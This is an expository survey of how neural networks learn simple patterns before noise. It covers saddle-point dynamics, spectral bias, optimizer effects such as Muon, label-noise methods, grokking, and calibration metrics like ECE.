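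Random label noise spreads about evenly across all directions, and most of them are usually weak. The model therefore fits only a small part of the noise early, the part that lies along the strong directions. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, the 1,000 training examples have about 10 directions with strengths near 1 and 990 with strengths near 0.01, so only about 1% of the label noise lies along the strong ones. After 50 steps, the model has fitted almost all of the pattern and little of the noise, which would produce the early peak in validation accuracy that Arpit and colleagues found.

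### Two-layer linear networks

In linear regression, the speed of learning along a direction depends only on the inputs. With a second layer, it also depends on how well the direction predicts the labels. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes a network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. The network computes only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because its output depends on the product of the two matrices.

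Saxe and colleagues assume inputs with the same variance in every direction, so that a one-layer model would learn all directions equally fast. They then split the correlations between inputs and outputs into components. Each component links one input pattern to one output pattern, with a strength s. If a and b are a component's weights in the first and second layer, then, with time measured in suitable units,

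da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

The weight in one layer controls how fast the weight in the other can change. If both start close to zero, their product grows very slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. If a and b are equal and their product starts at u₀, it reaches a value u after a time of

t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

The learning time is thus roughly proportional to 1/s. For example, if two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the stronger one reaches 99% of its final value at time 1.6, when the weaker one is at only 2.4%. The weaker one reaches 99% at time 5.8.

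Between these two times, the network hardly changes for a while. It has already learned the stronger component, and the weaker one is still too small to grow quickly. The network is near a saddle point, where all derivatives are zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The loss curve therefore alternates between flat stretches and sudden drops.

Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with those of a network that uses tanh, a smooth nonlinear function, on a dataset of 32 items with a tree-like structure. They found that the nonlinear network learned the components in much the same way, but warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

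### Saddle points in nonlinear networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) propose in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that many kinds of network move from one saddle point to the next and learn a more complex function each time. They count a function as simpler if it needs fewer units, where a unit is a neuron in a plain network, a filter in a convolutional network, or an attention head in a transformer.

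They prove that a wide network can copy a narrower one, for example by replacing one unit with two that have the same input weights and whose output weights add up to the original's. If the gradient of the loss is zero for the narrow network, it is also zero at the matching weights of the wide one. The best solution with one unit is therefore typically a saddle point for a network with many. They also prove that two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so a network that is effectively narrow stays that way until something makes the weights of its identical units differ.

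In linear networks, the components separate because they differ in strength. In some other networks, including a simplified form of attention, the units separate because they start with different weights. The simplest version of this second process is dv/dt = v², where doubling v quadruples its growth rate. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

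This difference leads to predictions that Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations. Giving all components the same strength removed the later pauses in a linear network but only shortened them in the attention model. Adding attention heads also shortened the pauses, while adding neurons to the linear network had little effect.

However, their analysis of the speed of learning covers only certain two-layer networks. They don't expect the pattern to hold for tanh networks in general, or for networks that start with large random weights. When the starting weights were of intermediate size, the pauses became less distinct, but the networks still learned roughly in order of complexity.

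For deeper nonlinear networks, the proofs mainly concern the first saddle point, where all weights are close to zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* shows that, in the deeper layers, a single component dominates the best direction out of this saddle. In layer 16, for instance, this component is at least twice as strong as any other.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first pause lasts in networks with smooth activation functions. It is inversely proportional to the size of the average product of input and target, so a stronger linear relationship between the two shortens the pause. But when such a network has a single output, it learns several features of the target together as it leaves the saddle, rather than one at a time. Deep networks therefore don't always learn in separate stages, even when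 they start with very small weights. The theory doesn't apply if the average product is zero, as in the parity task, where no single input number is correlated with the label.

### Slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest.

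The linear regression formula can describe how networks learn simple patterns first if we replace its directions with waves or similar functions. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) splits the remaining error into such functions and defines spectral bias as the slowly varying parts shrinking faster. In very wide, nearly linear networks, each function has a fixed strength that plays the role of λ. Belrose and colleagues note that common architectures give simple functions much higher strengths than complex ones.

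Spectral bias can explain why networks fit noise late. Noise that is independent for each example contains all frequencies equally, including high ones, which networks learn more slowly. Rahaman and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to the targets in a two-class version of MNIST. A low-frequency wave harmed the network's best validation score because the network fitted it early. A high-frequency wave made little difference to the best score, but the validation loss rose later in training as the network fitted the wave.

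In these experiments, frequency describes how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes, not how much fine detail a picture contains. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn high frequencies more easily when the data lie on a complicated curve or surface in the input space.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in modern classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, training changes that improved test accuracy tended to make the learned function vary faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class, so a function that is smooth everywhere may not be the most accurate.

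### Examples that push the weights the same way

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) offers an explanation of what makes a pattern strong, based on how the derivatives of individual examples combine. If m examples push the weights in the same direction, the squared length of their summed derivatives is m² times that of one example. If they push in unrelated directions, it is about m times that of one example. For small steps, the drop in the loss is proportional to this squared length. A hundred examples that push in the same direction therefore lower their total loss about a hundred times as fast as a hundred that push in unrelated directions.

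In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) train a linear model on four examples and test it on a fifth. Every example has one feature of its own and one that all five share. Both equal the label, which is 1 or −1, and all other features are zero. In the average derivative, the component for the shared feature is four times as large as the one for each training example's own feature. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each training example's own feature, so the model's output for the test example has the right sign. Without the shared feature, the model would have to fit each training example separately, and its output for the test example would be zero.

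Now suppose one training example has its label flipped. The training inputs have one strong direction, with λ = 1.25, and three weak ones, with λ = 0.25. At a learning rate of 0.1, the model's output for the mislabeled example has the sign of the true label for the first 12 steps, then changes to the sign of the wrong label. Image classifiers trained on partly random labels also switched from true to wrong labels during training.

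In this example, the shared pattern is strong because more examples contain it. This gives some support to Biderman and colleagues' objection that networks may favor frequent patterns rather than simple ones. But the size of a feature's values also matters. Doubling them quadruples the feature's variance, so a rarer pattern can still be stronger if its values are larger.

Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST by shuffling the labels of 25% to 100% of the training images. The networks learned the correctly labeled images faster than the mislabeled ones. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the correctly labeled images accounted for most of the drop in the loss until the network had fitted them, and then the mislabeled images did. With 75%, the mislabeled images contributed more throughout because there were so many of them. These estimates used a sample of only 400 examples and 600 weights,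 and Chatterjee considered the difference in contribution per image during the first steps only somewhat significant.

Stephenson and colleagues derive a similar result for cross-entropy loss. They split its derivative into a part that depends on the labels and a part that doesn't. The label-independent part is small at the start of training because the network gives all classes similar probabilities. The label-dependent part depends on how the labels correlate with the network's internal features, and for a large number of random labels this correlation averages out to almost zero. They measure both parts in VGG16 and find that correctly labeled images dominate the label-dependent part early on. The argument holds only near the start of training.

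Researchers can test this more directly by changing how training combines the derivatives. In the four-example model, the weight on each individual feature has a non-zero derivative for only one example, so the median of the four derivatives is zero. If training used the median instead of the average, these weights would never move, and the model would learn only the shared feature. Chatterjee and Zielinski report that methods of this kind, which suppress weak directions, reduce memorization and improve generalization.

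### The functions that random weights compute

Gradient descent learns simple patterns first, but a network can also be biased toward simple functions before any training. If we choose its weights at random, simple functions can be much more likely than complex ones because many more settings of the weights produce them. The mapping from weights to the functions they compute is called the parameter-function map.

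Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) found that the functions random weights are more likely to compute tend to be simpler. As *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains, one of their measures of simplicity was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low if a function's list of outputs contains many repeated patterns. According to Belrose and colleagues, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also estimated how likely random weights that fit the training set perfectly are to compute a given function. This probability correlated well with how often SGD found the same function.

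We can't tell from the correlation alone whether SGD finds simple functions because it reaches them first or because so many weight settings produce them. Both effects often favor the same functions. For example, when Rahaman and colleagues slightly changed the weights of a trained network at random, the rapidly varying parts of its function changed much more than the slowly varying parts. Rapidly varying functions therefore need finely tuned weights, so fewer settings produce them, and networks also learn them last.

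Each preference can occur without the other. In the random-draw experiment that Wilson cites, networks generalized well without any training, so the order of learning can't have been the cause. In linear regression, two optimizers that start from zero can learn the directions in different orders and still reach the same solution, so a preference for that solution can't explain the order.

A network's architecture affects how strongly it prefers simple functions at the start of training. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, attribute much of this preference to the choice of activation function and note that gradient descent can strengthen it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on networks with specially designed activation functions that prefer complex functions instead.

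The training settings affect how much of a network's initial preference survives training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different sizes of starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels, but their average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs barely narrowed this gap. With the Adam optimizer, the gap was 4.3 points, and with well-tuned SGD it disappeared. The study varied the size of the starting weights and didn't measure simplicity directly, but it shows that we can't predict a trained network's behavior from its random starting point alone.

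Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, suggest a link between the two preferences. In their theory, randomness in training gradually changes a network so that it learns fastest in the directions that the most weight settings can produce. For ReLU networks, these are the smooth directions. The effect grows with the randomness and disappears without it. The learning order in linear regression doesn't need randomness, so varying the randomness in training could help separate the two explanations.

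### Changing the optimizer

If gradient descent learns strong patterns first because they produce larger steps, an optimizer that makes all the steps equal should remove this order. Muon, which developers have used to train language models such as DeepSeek-V4, does almost exactly this. For each weight matrix, it averages the matrix of derivatives over recent steps, splits the result into components and gives them all approximately the same size. Theorists usually study a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which makes the sizes exactly equal and doesn't average over steps.

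*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary and spectral gradient descent in linear models with several outputs. With ordinary gradient descent, the components follow the linear regression formula. With spectral gradient descent, every component grows by the learning rate η at each step until it reaches its final value. If η is 0.1, two components with a final value of 1 both take ten steps, even if their strengths are 1 and 0.01. Under the paper's assumptions, both methods reach the same solution.

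In two-layer linear networks, the spectral version of gradient descent even reverses the order, learning weaker components first. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) explain in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that gradient descent learns a component of strength s in time proportional to 1/s, while the spectral version takes time proportional to √s. Under the spectral version, the weights in both layers grow at a constant rate, so their product reaches a small value sooner than a large one. A component with strength 1 takes half as long as one with strength 4. The spectral version is faster than gradient descent because it avoids the saddle points. In a simplified attention model, it trains all heads at once, whereas gradient descent trains them one by one.

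An optimizer that doesn't learn the strongest patterns first can do better on rare classes. In the model that Vasudeva and colleagues studied, common classes have stronger patterns, so gradient descent learns rare classes last. They then trained ResNets on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 20 times as many images as others. Muon did better than two related optimizers on the rare classes, especially early in training, and about as well on the common ones.

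A network trained with spectral gradient descent may fail to learn what different tasks have in common. In one experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, a linear network had to apply the same rule to seven types of input and seven types of output, with a shared layer in the middle. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both SGD and spectral gradient descent fitted these perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD got the other combinations right. Its shared layer used about four dimensions, the number the rule needs. The network trained with spectral gradient descent used many more and had memorized the combinations separately.

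They found a similar difference in a small transformer trained with the full version of Muon. The task was to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When tested on steps of −2, the model trained with SGD did nearly as well as on steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. Presenting the data in a planned order didn't help Muon, but imposing an order on how the weights were learned did. This is good evidence that the order of learning itself matters for finding shared structure.

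These experiments test whether Muon learns strong patterns before weak ones. They don't include wrong labels, so they can't show whether it memorizes noise sooner. They are also small, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to large models, though they cite a study in which GPT-2 models trained with Muon memorized more than those trained with SGD or Adam. Comparing Muon with SGD on large models is difficult because SGD is often unstable when training them.

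Neither optimizer is always better, even in small networks. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with an added pixel whose position indicated the label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, because networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer. When the pixel was bright enough to become the stronger pattern, they learned it first and Muon did better.

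## When learning simple patterns first helps and when it fails

When some training labels are wrong, networks fit most of the correct labels before the wrong ones, so for a while their predictions are correct more often than the labels are. Practitioners can use this by stopping training before the network fits the wrong labels, changing the loss to keep it from fitting them, or training only on examples with a low loss.

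### Stopping early

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove a guarantee for early stopping. They assume that the inputs form tight clusters, that all inputs in a cluster have the same true class, and that at most a share ρ of the labels in each cluster is wrong. The classes are numbers between −1 and 1, at least δ apart, and the network has one hidden layer and a single output. If the network is wide enough and

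ρ ≤ δ/8

then, with high probability, gradient descent reaches a point where the network gives the true class for every training input, including the mislabeled ones. The number of steps this takes depends on the clusters and not on the number of examples.

With two classes, labeled −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, δ is 2/9 and the limit is below 3%. Real networks can tolerate many more wrong labels. Li and colleagues randomized half of the MNIST training labels, stopped training early, and found that the network still assigned nearly all training images to their true classes.

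As in linear regression, the proof relies on the true pattern lying along a few directions in which training is fast, and the label noise lying along directions in which it is slow. To fit even one wrong label, the network must give very different outputs for two nearly identical inputs, which requires its weights to move far from their starting values.

People often have to decide when to stop training without any labels known to be correct. A validation set with random label errors can still guide that choice. If half of the labels in a ten-class validation set are random, a network with true accuracy a will match a share 0.5a + 0.05 of them, so the most accurate epoch still scores best, apart from chance variation. However, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that most studies report either the best test accuracy or the average over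 the last epochs. Both require the test set, so neither shows how well someone could choose the stopping point without it. The benchmark also reports the test accuracy at the epoch that scores best on noisy validation labels.

### Training on the examples with the lowest loss

Early in training, mislabeled examples tend to have a higher loss than correctly labeled ones. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference to filter the data while training two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The networks keep every example at first, then drop a growing share of each batch over the first ten epochs, until that share equals the share of wrong labels.

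If a single network selects its own training examples, a wrongly selected example would make it more likely to select similar ones later. Two networks with different starting weights make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's. On CIFAR-10 with 50% wrong labels, co-teaching reached 74.0% test accuracy, compared with 71.1% for a method in which one network selects its own examples and 48.9% for ordinary training. The second network helped more when the errors were less random. When 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one particular other class, co-teaching reached 72.6% and the one-network method 58.1%.

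*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes selection by low loss as widely used, but notes that the share of examples to drop is hard to estimate and that the share of wrong labels varies between batches. Test accuracy can depend heavily on the share dropped. On MNIST with 45% of labels changed to one other class, Han and colleagues got 87.6% test accuracy when they dropped 45% of each batch, 97.9% when they dropped 56%, and 69.5% when they dropped 68%. Newer methods often select from the whole training set instead of one batch at a time, but they usually have to evaluate every example before each epoch, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

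### Changing the loss

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, keep all the examples and labels. Once a network has learned the shared patterns, the derivatives of cross-entropy are close to zero for correctly labeled examples, so these examples hardly affect the weights. The mislabeled examples then have the largest derivatives and cause most of the change in the weights. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens even in a two-class linear classifier, provided there are nearly as many features as examples.

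They add a second term to the loss of each example:

λ log(1 − p·t)

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and t is a vector of target probabilities, computed from the network's own earlier outputs. The term is lowest when the network keeps giving the answers it gave before.

Suppose an image of a cat is labeled "dog", and the network has so far given "cat" a probability of 0.9. In a two-class problem with t equal to p, cross-entropy contributes a derivative of 0.9 for the cat logit, so a gradient step would push that logit down. The new term contributes −0.4λ. With λ = 3, the total is −0.3, so the step pushes the cat logit up slightly instead. If the label is correct, cross-entropy contributes only −0.1, but the total is −1.3, so the image continues to influence training.

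Liu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. A 34-layer ResNet trained in the ordinary way eventually memorized the wrong labels. With the extra term, it did not, and it reached high accuracy on both correctly labeled and mislabeled images.

### Errors that depend on the input

These methods work because the network can't predict which labels are wrong. Human errors are often more predictable. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 photographs contains 500 pickup trucks, and annotators label 400 of them "automobile". These errors affect less than 1% of all labels but 80% of the labels on pickup trucks, far above the limit in the theorem of Li and colleagues.

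The 400 images all push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns that pickup trucks are automobiles as easily as it would learn a true pattern with the same number of examples. The wrong labels then have a low loss and the 100 correct ones have a high loss, so selection by loss discards the correct ones. Early-learning regularization also fails, because the network's earlier outputs already contain the mistake. If the same annotators labeled the validation set, early stopping favors a network that repeats their mistake.

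A network can also make the same mistakes as annotators without learning them from wrong labels. Baldock and colleagues' networks mistook birds against a blue sky for airplanes, and a hurried annotator might do the same. The experiments by Han and colleagues don't test such cases, because their wrong labels depend only on the image's class. Researchers now study image-dependent label errors separately, for example in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026).

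### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

A weak model's mistakes also depend on the input, yet a stronger model trained on its labels can still outperform it. Burns and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of people who supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on the small model's answers and measured how much of the gap it recovered between the small model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on true labels. For example, if the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger model reaches 90% when trained on true labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

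The strong models consistently did better than their weak supervisors, though much of the gap remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues then added a loss term that rewards the strong model for confident answers even when they contradict the weak labels, much as early-learning regularization does. With this term, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to GPT-3.5 level on language tasks. The gains were much smaller for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Some strong models also began to imitate the weak model's errors during training, so stopping earlier would have helped them.

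Later theory describes when to expect a gain. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur study regression with squared error. They assume that the true function is among those the strong model can learn, and that any average of two learnable functions is learnable as well. Training on weak labels then finds the learnable function closest to the weak model, and a geometric argument gives

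strong model's error ≤ weak model's error − disagreement between the two

If the weak model's error is 0.10 and the strong model differs from it by 0.04, the strong model's error is at most 0.06. A strong model that can reproduce the weak model's mistakes exactly gains nothing. So whether the strong model can easily learn to copy the errors matters more than whether they depend on the input.

### Simple patterns that are less reliable

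So far, the simple pattern has been right and the wrong labels have been exceptions to it. But a dataset can also contain a simple pattern that is right less often than a complex one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such a dataset, with two classes and 50 features, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. A single threshold on the first feature separates the classes, except in the 10% of examples where the feature carries no information, so it predicts only 95% of the labels correctly. Each of the other 49 features predicts every label, but the two classes alternate along it in seven bands, so separating them takes six thresholds.

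Small networks trained on all 50 features reached only about 95% test accuracy. To find out which features they used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex ones made no difference. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% when trained without the simple one.

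Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, above the 95% that the simple feature allows, so they must have memorized many of the uninformative examples. They did this even though a rule that covered all of those examples was available.

The effect also appears with images. Shah and colleagues stacked MNIST digits on top of CIFAR-10 photographs, so that a zero always came with an automobile and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy, but after it was trained on the stacked images, its answers stayed the same when the photograph was replaced. Training several networks and combining their predictions did not solve the problem.

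These datasets separate simple and complex features much more cleanly than real datasets. A stronger simplicity bias is also not always harmful when the test data differ from the training data. Chang and colleagues adjusted the bias in versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. A stronger preference for simple functions was associated with better accuracy on images from a different source, but also with weaker resistance to adversarially altered images when the attacks targeted the model directly.

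### When more data changes the pattern a network uses

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from a simple pattern to a more reliable one. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, we could send a rule and then the corrections to its predictions. If the rule takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of ℓ bits of correction per label, the total is L + Nℓ. A complex rule costs more once, but saves bits on every example, so it becomes the cheaper choice when N exceeds

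(L_complex − L_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex)

In one of their experiments, a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5. The digit's shape always gives the right answer. Its color does so 75% of the time, so encoding each label still takes 0.81 bits once the color is known. If the color rule took 50 bits to describe and the shape rule 5,000 (invented numbers), the switch from color to shape would come at about 6,100 examples. A more reliable shortcut takes more data to overcome. If the color were right 90% of the time, the switch would come at about 10,600 examples.

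More data can also have the opposite effect. In a second experiment, the shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Each image also carried one of 100 small watermarks, which determined which label each color indicated, so the watermark and color together gave the label exactly. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the shape, but with more data they relied on the watermark and color, a rule that would fail on images from a new source with different watermarks.

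Across many variations of the two experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the prediction itself depends on how networks learn, because Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's length by training networks on datasets in which only the relevant feature is informative and adding up their excess loss until they have learned the rule. A rule therefore counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The result shows that the difficulty of learning each feature separately predicts which one a network will use when both are present. The networks also switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. All of the networks were small MLPs.

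This account suggests that the networks of Shah and colleagues might also have switched to the complex rule with enough data. But their simple feature leaves only 0.1 bits per label to correct, so it would take ten more examples to offset each additional bit in the complex rule.

### Noise in the inputs

Noise can also make a simple pattern fit the training data best even when that pattern is wrong for data without noise. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of bits. They computed each label from the correct bits, then flipped some of the bits at random. To check whether the model had learned the original rule, they tested it on strings without errors.

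Suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped. If all three bits arrive as 1, the chance that they are all correct is 0.7³, or about 34%. The best guess is therefore 0, whatever the input. A model that always predicts 0 minimizes its error on the noisy data, but it will be wrong about every clean input where the three bits are all 1.

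Transformers learned two well-known kinds of rule from noisy strings more reliably than LSTMs, an older recurrent design. The rules were parity (whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd) and the majority of an odd number of bits. In some of the majority tasks, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. But for both kinds of rule, the best guess from a noisy string is the rule applied to that string, so tests that use only these rules make transformers look more robust than they are.

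Peters and colleagues also tried 3,200 random rules that each depended on five to eight bits. The transformers were nearly as accurate as possible on noisy strings, but generally failed to learn the original rule. If the best guess under noise were a different function from the original rule, any model that minimizes its error would fail to learn that rule, so this result doesn't yet show that simplicity bias caused the failure.

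To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues chose a rule that was almost as accurate on noisy strings as a much simpler one. The transformers learned the simpler rule. They could learn the original rule when the loss also rewarded functions whose output changes easily when one bit changes, but only if the reward had the right strength. LSTMs also failed to learn the original rule, but because they memorized the training strings. The effects mostly require high noise rates, and Peters and colleagues caution that natural data may not be that noisy.

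*Sometimes less is more* compares transformers with MLPs on parity tasks with some wrong labels. The transformers were less affected by the noise, but they had trouble learning parities over many bits even with a lot of data, while the MLPs improved steadily with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used dropout and weight decay, which the MLPs did not, so the architecture may not be the only cause of these differences.

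### Grokking: when memorization comes first

In all the examples so far, the network learns some shared pattern early, even if it is the wrong one. In grokking, the network fits the training data first and generalizes only much later. Researchers discovered this in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching a prime p, much as hours wrap around on a clock. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 times 5 is 10, which wraps around to 3.

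A common explanation, which Song and Ye attribute to Varma and colleagues, is that the network contains two competing solutions. It learns the memorizing solution quickly. The general solution takes longer to learn but produces the same outputs with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favors it. This explains why networks eventually generalize, but not why some grok and others generalize immediately.

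Song and Ye measured how long two-layer transformers of many sizes take to generalize and to memorize. For the generalization time, they trained the models on half of all possible divisions modulo p and counted the epochs until accuracy on the other half reached 99%. For the memorization time, they trained the same models on the same number of examples with random labels and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 99%.

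As the models grew, they passed through three regimes:

- The smallest models learned neither the training set nor the rule within the time allowed.
- Somewhat larger models generalized without delay. Their generalization time was shorter than their memorization time.
- Still larger models grokked. Their memorization time had fallen to about the level of their generalization time or below it.

In the middle regime, a network has room to memorize the data but does not yet grok. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 examples, and random labels for them would contain about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, so a model with 55,000 parameters could store those labels. But the curves they fitted to the two times cross only at about 240,000 parameters, where both times are around 100 epochs.

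Song and Ye counted a model size as grokking consistently if generalization lagged behind memorization in all ten runs with different starting weights. Across ten primes, the size at which this began had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the two times crossed. Both sizes depend on the prime, which alone could produce a high correlation. But the crossing point predicted the onset better than the prime did, and adding the prime did not clearly improve the prediction.

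However, grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than the size at the crossing. One possible reason is that a network learning division also memorizes some examples, so the measured generalization time also includes some memorization. The gap also changed with the learning rate, weight decay and type of arithmetic, so predicting the exact onset requires new measurements for each setting. Experiments with deeper models and different starting weights produced too few usable comparisons to tell whether the pattern holds in those cases.

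The fitted curves for a model with P parameters are

T_gen = A pᵃ P⁻ᵇ and T_mem = B exp(γf)

where f is the number of bits in the random labels divided by the model's capacity. The fitted values include a = −0.45, b = 1.11, B = 2.9 and γ = 15.5. Memorization time rises exponentially as the data fill more of the model's capacity, so it falls steeply at first as models grow. It then levels off at about three epochs, while generalization time keeps falling. The curves can therefore cross twice, with grokking expected only between the two crossings. For p = 113, the second crossing is at roughly 5 million parameters.

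A larger prime means more training examples, so models take longer to memorize but slightly less time to generalize. The range of model sizes that grok should therefore narrow as the prime increases. Song and Ye fitted the curves to primes from 97 to 139 and calculated that the two crossings would meet at p = 167.89, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Above that value, no model size should grok consistently. Their tests on larger primes supported the trend but showed a somewhat higher limit. They found five cases of consistent grokking, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

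These results suggest that networks usually learn simple patterns first because they can learn a shared rule faster than they can memorize examples one by one. In photographs with random label errors, thousands of images push the weights toward the same patterns, so the network learns those patterns well before it memorizes the wrong labels. The rule for modular division is much harder to find, and a large model with few examples can memorize them before it finds the rule. More data slows memorization, so the model may learn the rule first. Similarly, the networks of Shah and colleagues may have learned none of the complex features because they had already memorized the examples that the simple feature left undecided.

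## Overconfidence: how it is measured and which image classifiers show it

The experiments so far measure whether a network predicts the right class. The third finding is about the probability the network assigns to that class, which matters when people use that probability to make decisions. Suppose a hospital asks a doctor to review every X-ray on which a network's confidence is below 90%. If the network is right only 75% of the time on the rest, a quarter of the unreviewed diagnoses will be wrong.

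### Calibration, reliability diagrams and ECE

A network is calibrated if its confidence equals its accuracy at every level of confidence, so that 80 out of 100 answers with 80% confidence are right. Guo and colleagues write this condition as

P(the predicted class is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

To test whether confidence matches accuracy, researchers sort a classifier's answers into bins, such as all those with a confidence between 80% and 90%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. They need bins because a single answer is either right or wrong, and even in a large test set very few answers have exactly the same confidence.

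A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points of a calibrated network lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap may affect only a few answers.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

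ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. For example, suppose a network makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins. In the first bin, 60 predictions have 95% confidence and 80% accuracy. In the second, 40 predictions have 65% confidence and 60% accuracy. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

This network is overconfident in both bins, so its ECE equals the difference between its average confidence (83%) and its accuracy (72%). If its accuracy in the second bin were 70% instead, the ECE would still be 11%, but the network would be underconfident in that bin and its average confidence would exceed its overall accuracy by only 7 points. We therefore can't tell from ECE alone whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

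### The networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues measured ECE for 19 combinations of network and dataset, using 15 bins of equal width. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, with confidence well above its accuracy. LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, was less accurate but had an ECE of only 4.85%. Eleven of the 19 values were between 4% and 10%. Two were below 1%, for house numbers and Reuters news articles. But those networks had error rates of only 2% to 3%, so their ECE was about as large relative to their error rate as for the other combinations.

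How much old and new networks differ in calibration depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet had an ECE of 4.6% and LeNet had one of 3.02%. The paper's other evidence about older networks is a 2005 study that found them well calibrated, but only on tasks with two classes.

To find out what makes calibration worse, Guo and colleagues varied one feature of a network at a time:

- **Depth and width.** They added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and added filters to one with 14 layers. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially in both cases. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.
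- **Batch normalization.** This technique rescales the values inside a network during training, which makes very deep networks easier to train. It made a six-layer convolutional network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever the learning rate.
- **Weight decay.** More weight decay improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet, and continued to do so well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Someone who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore choose too little of it for good calibration.

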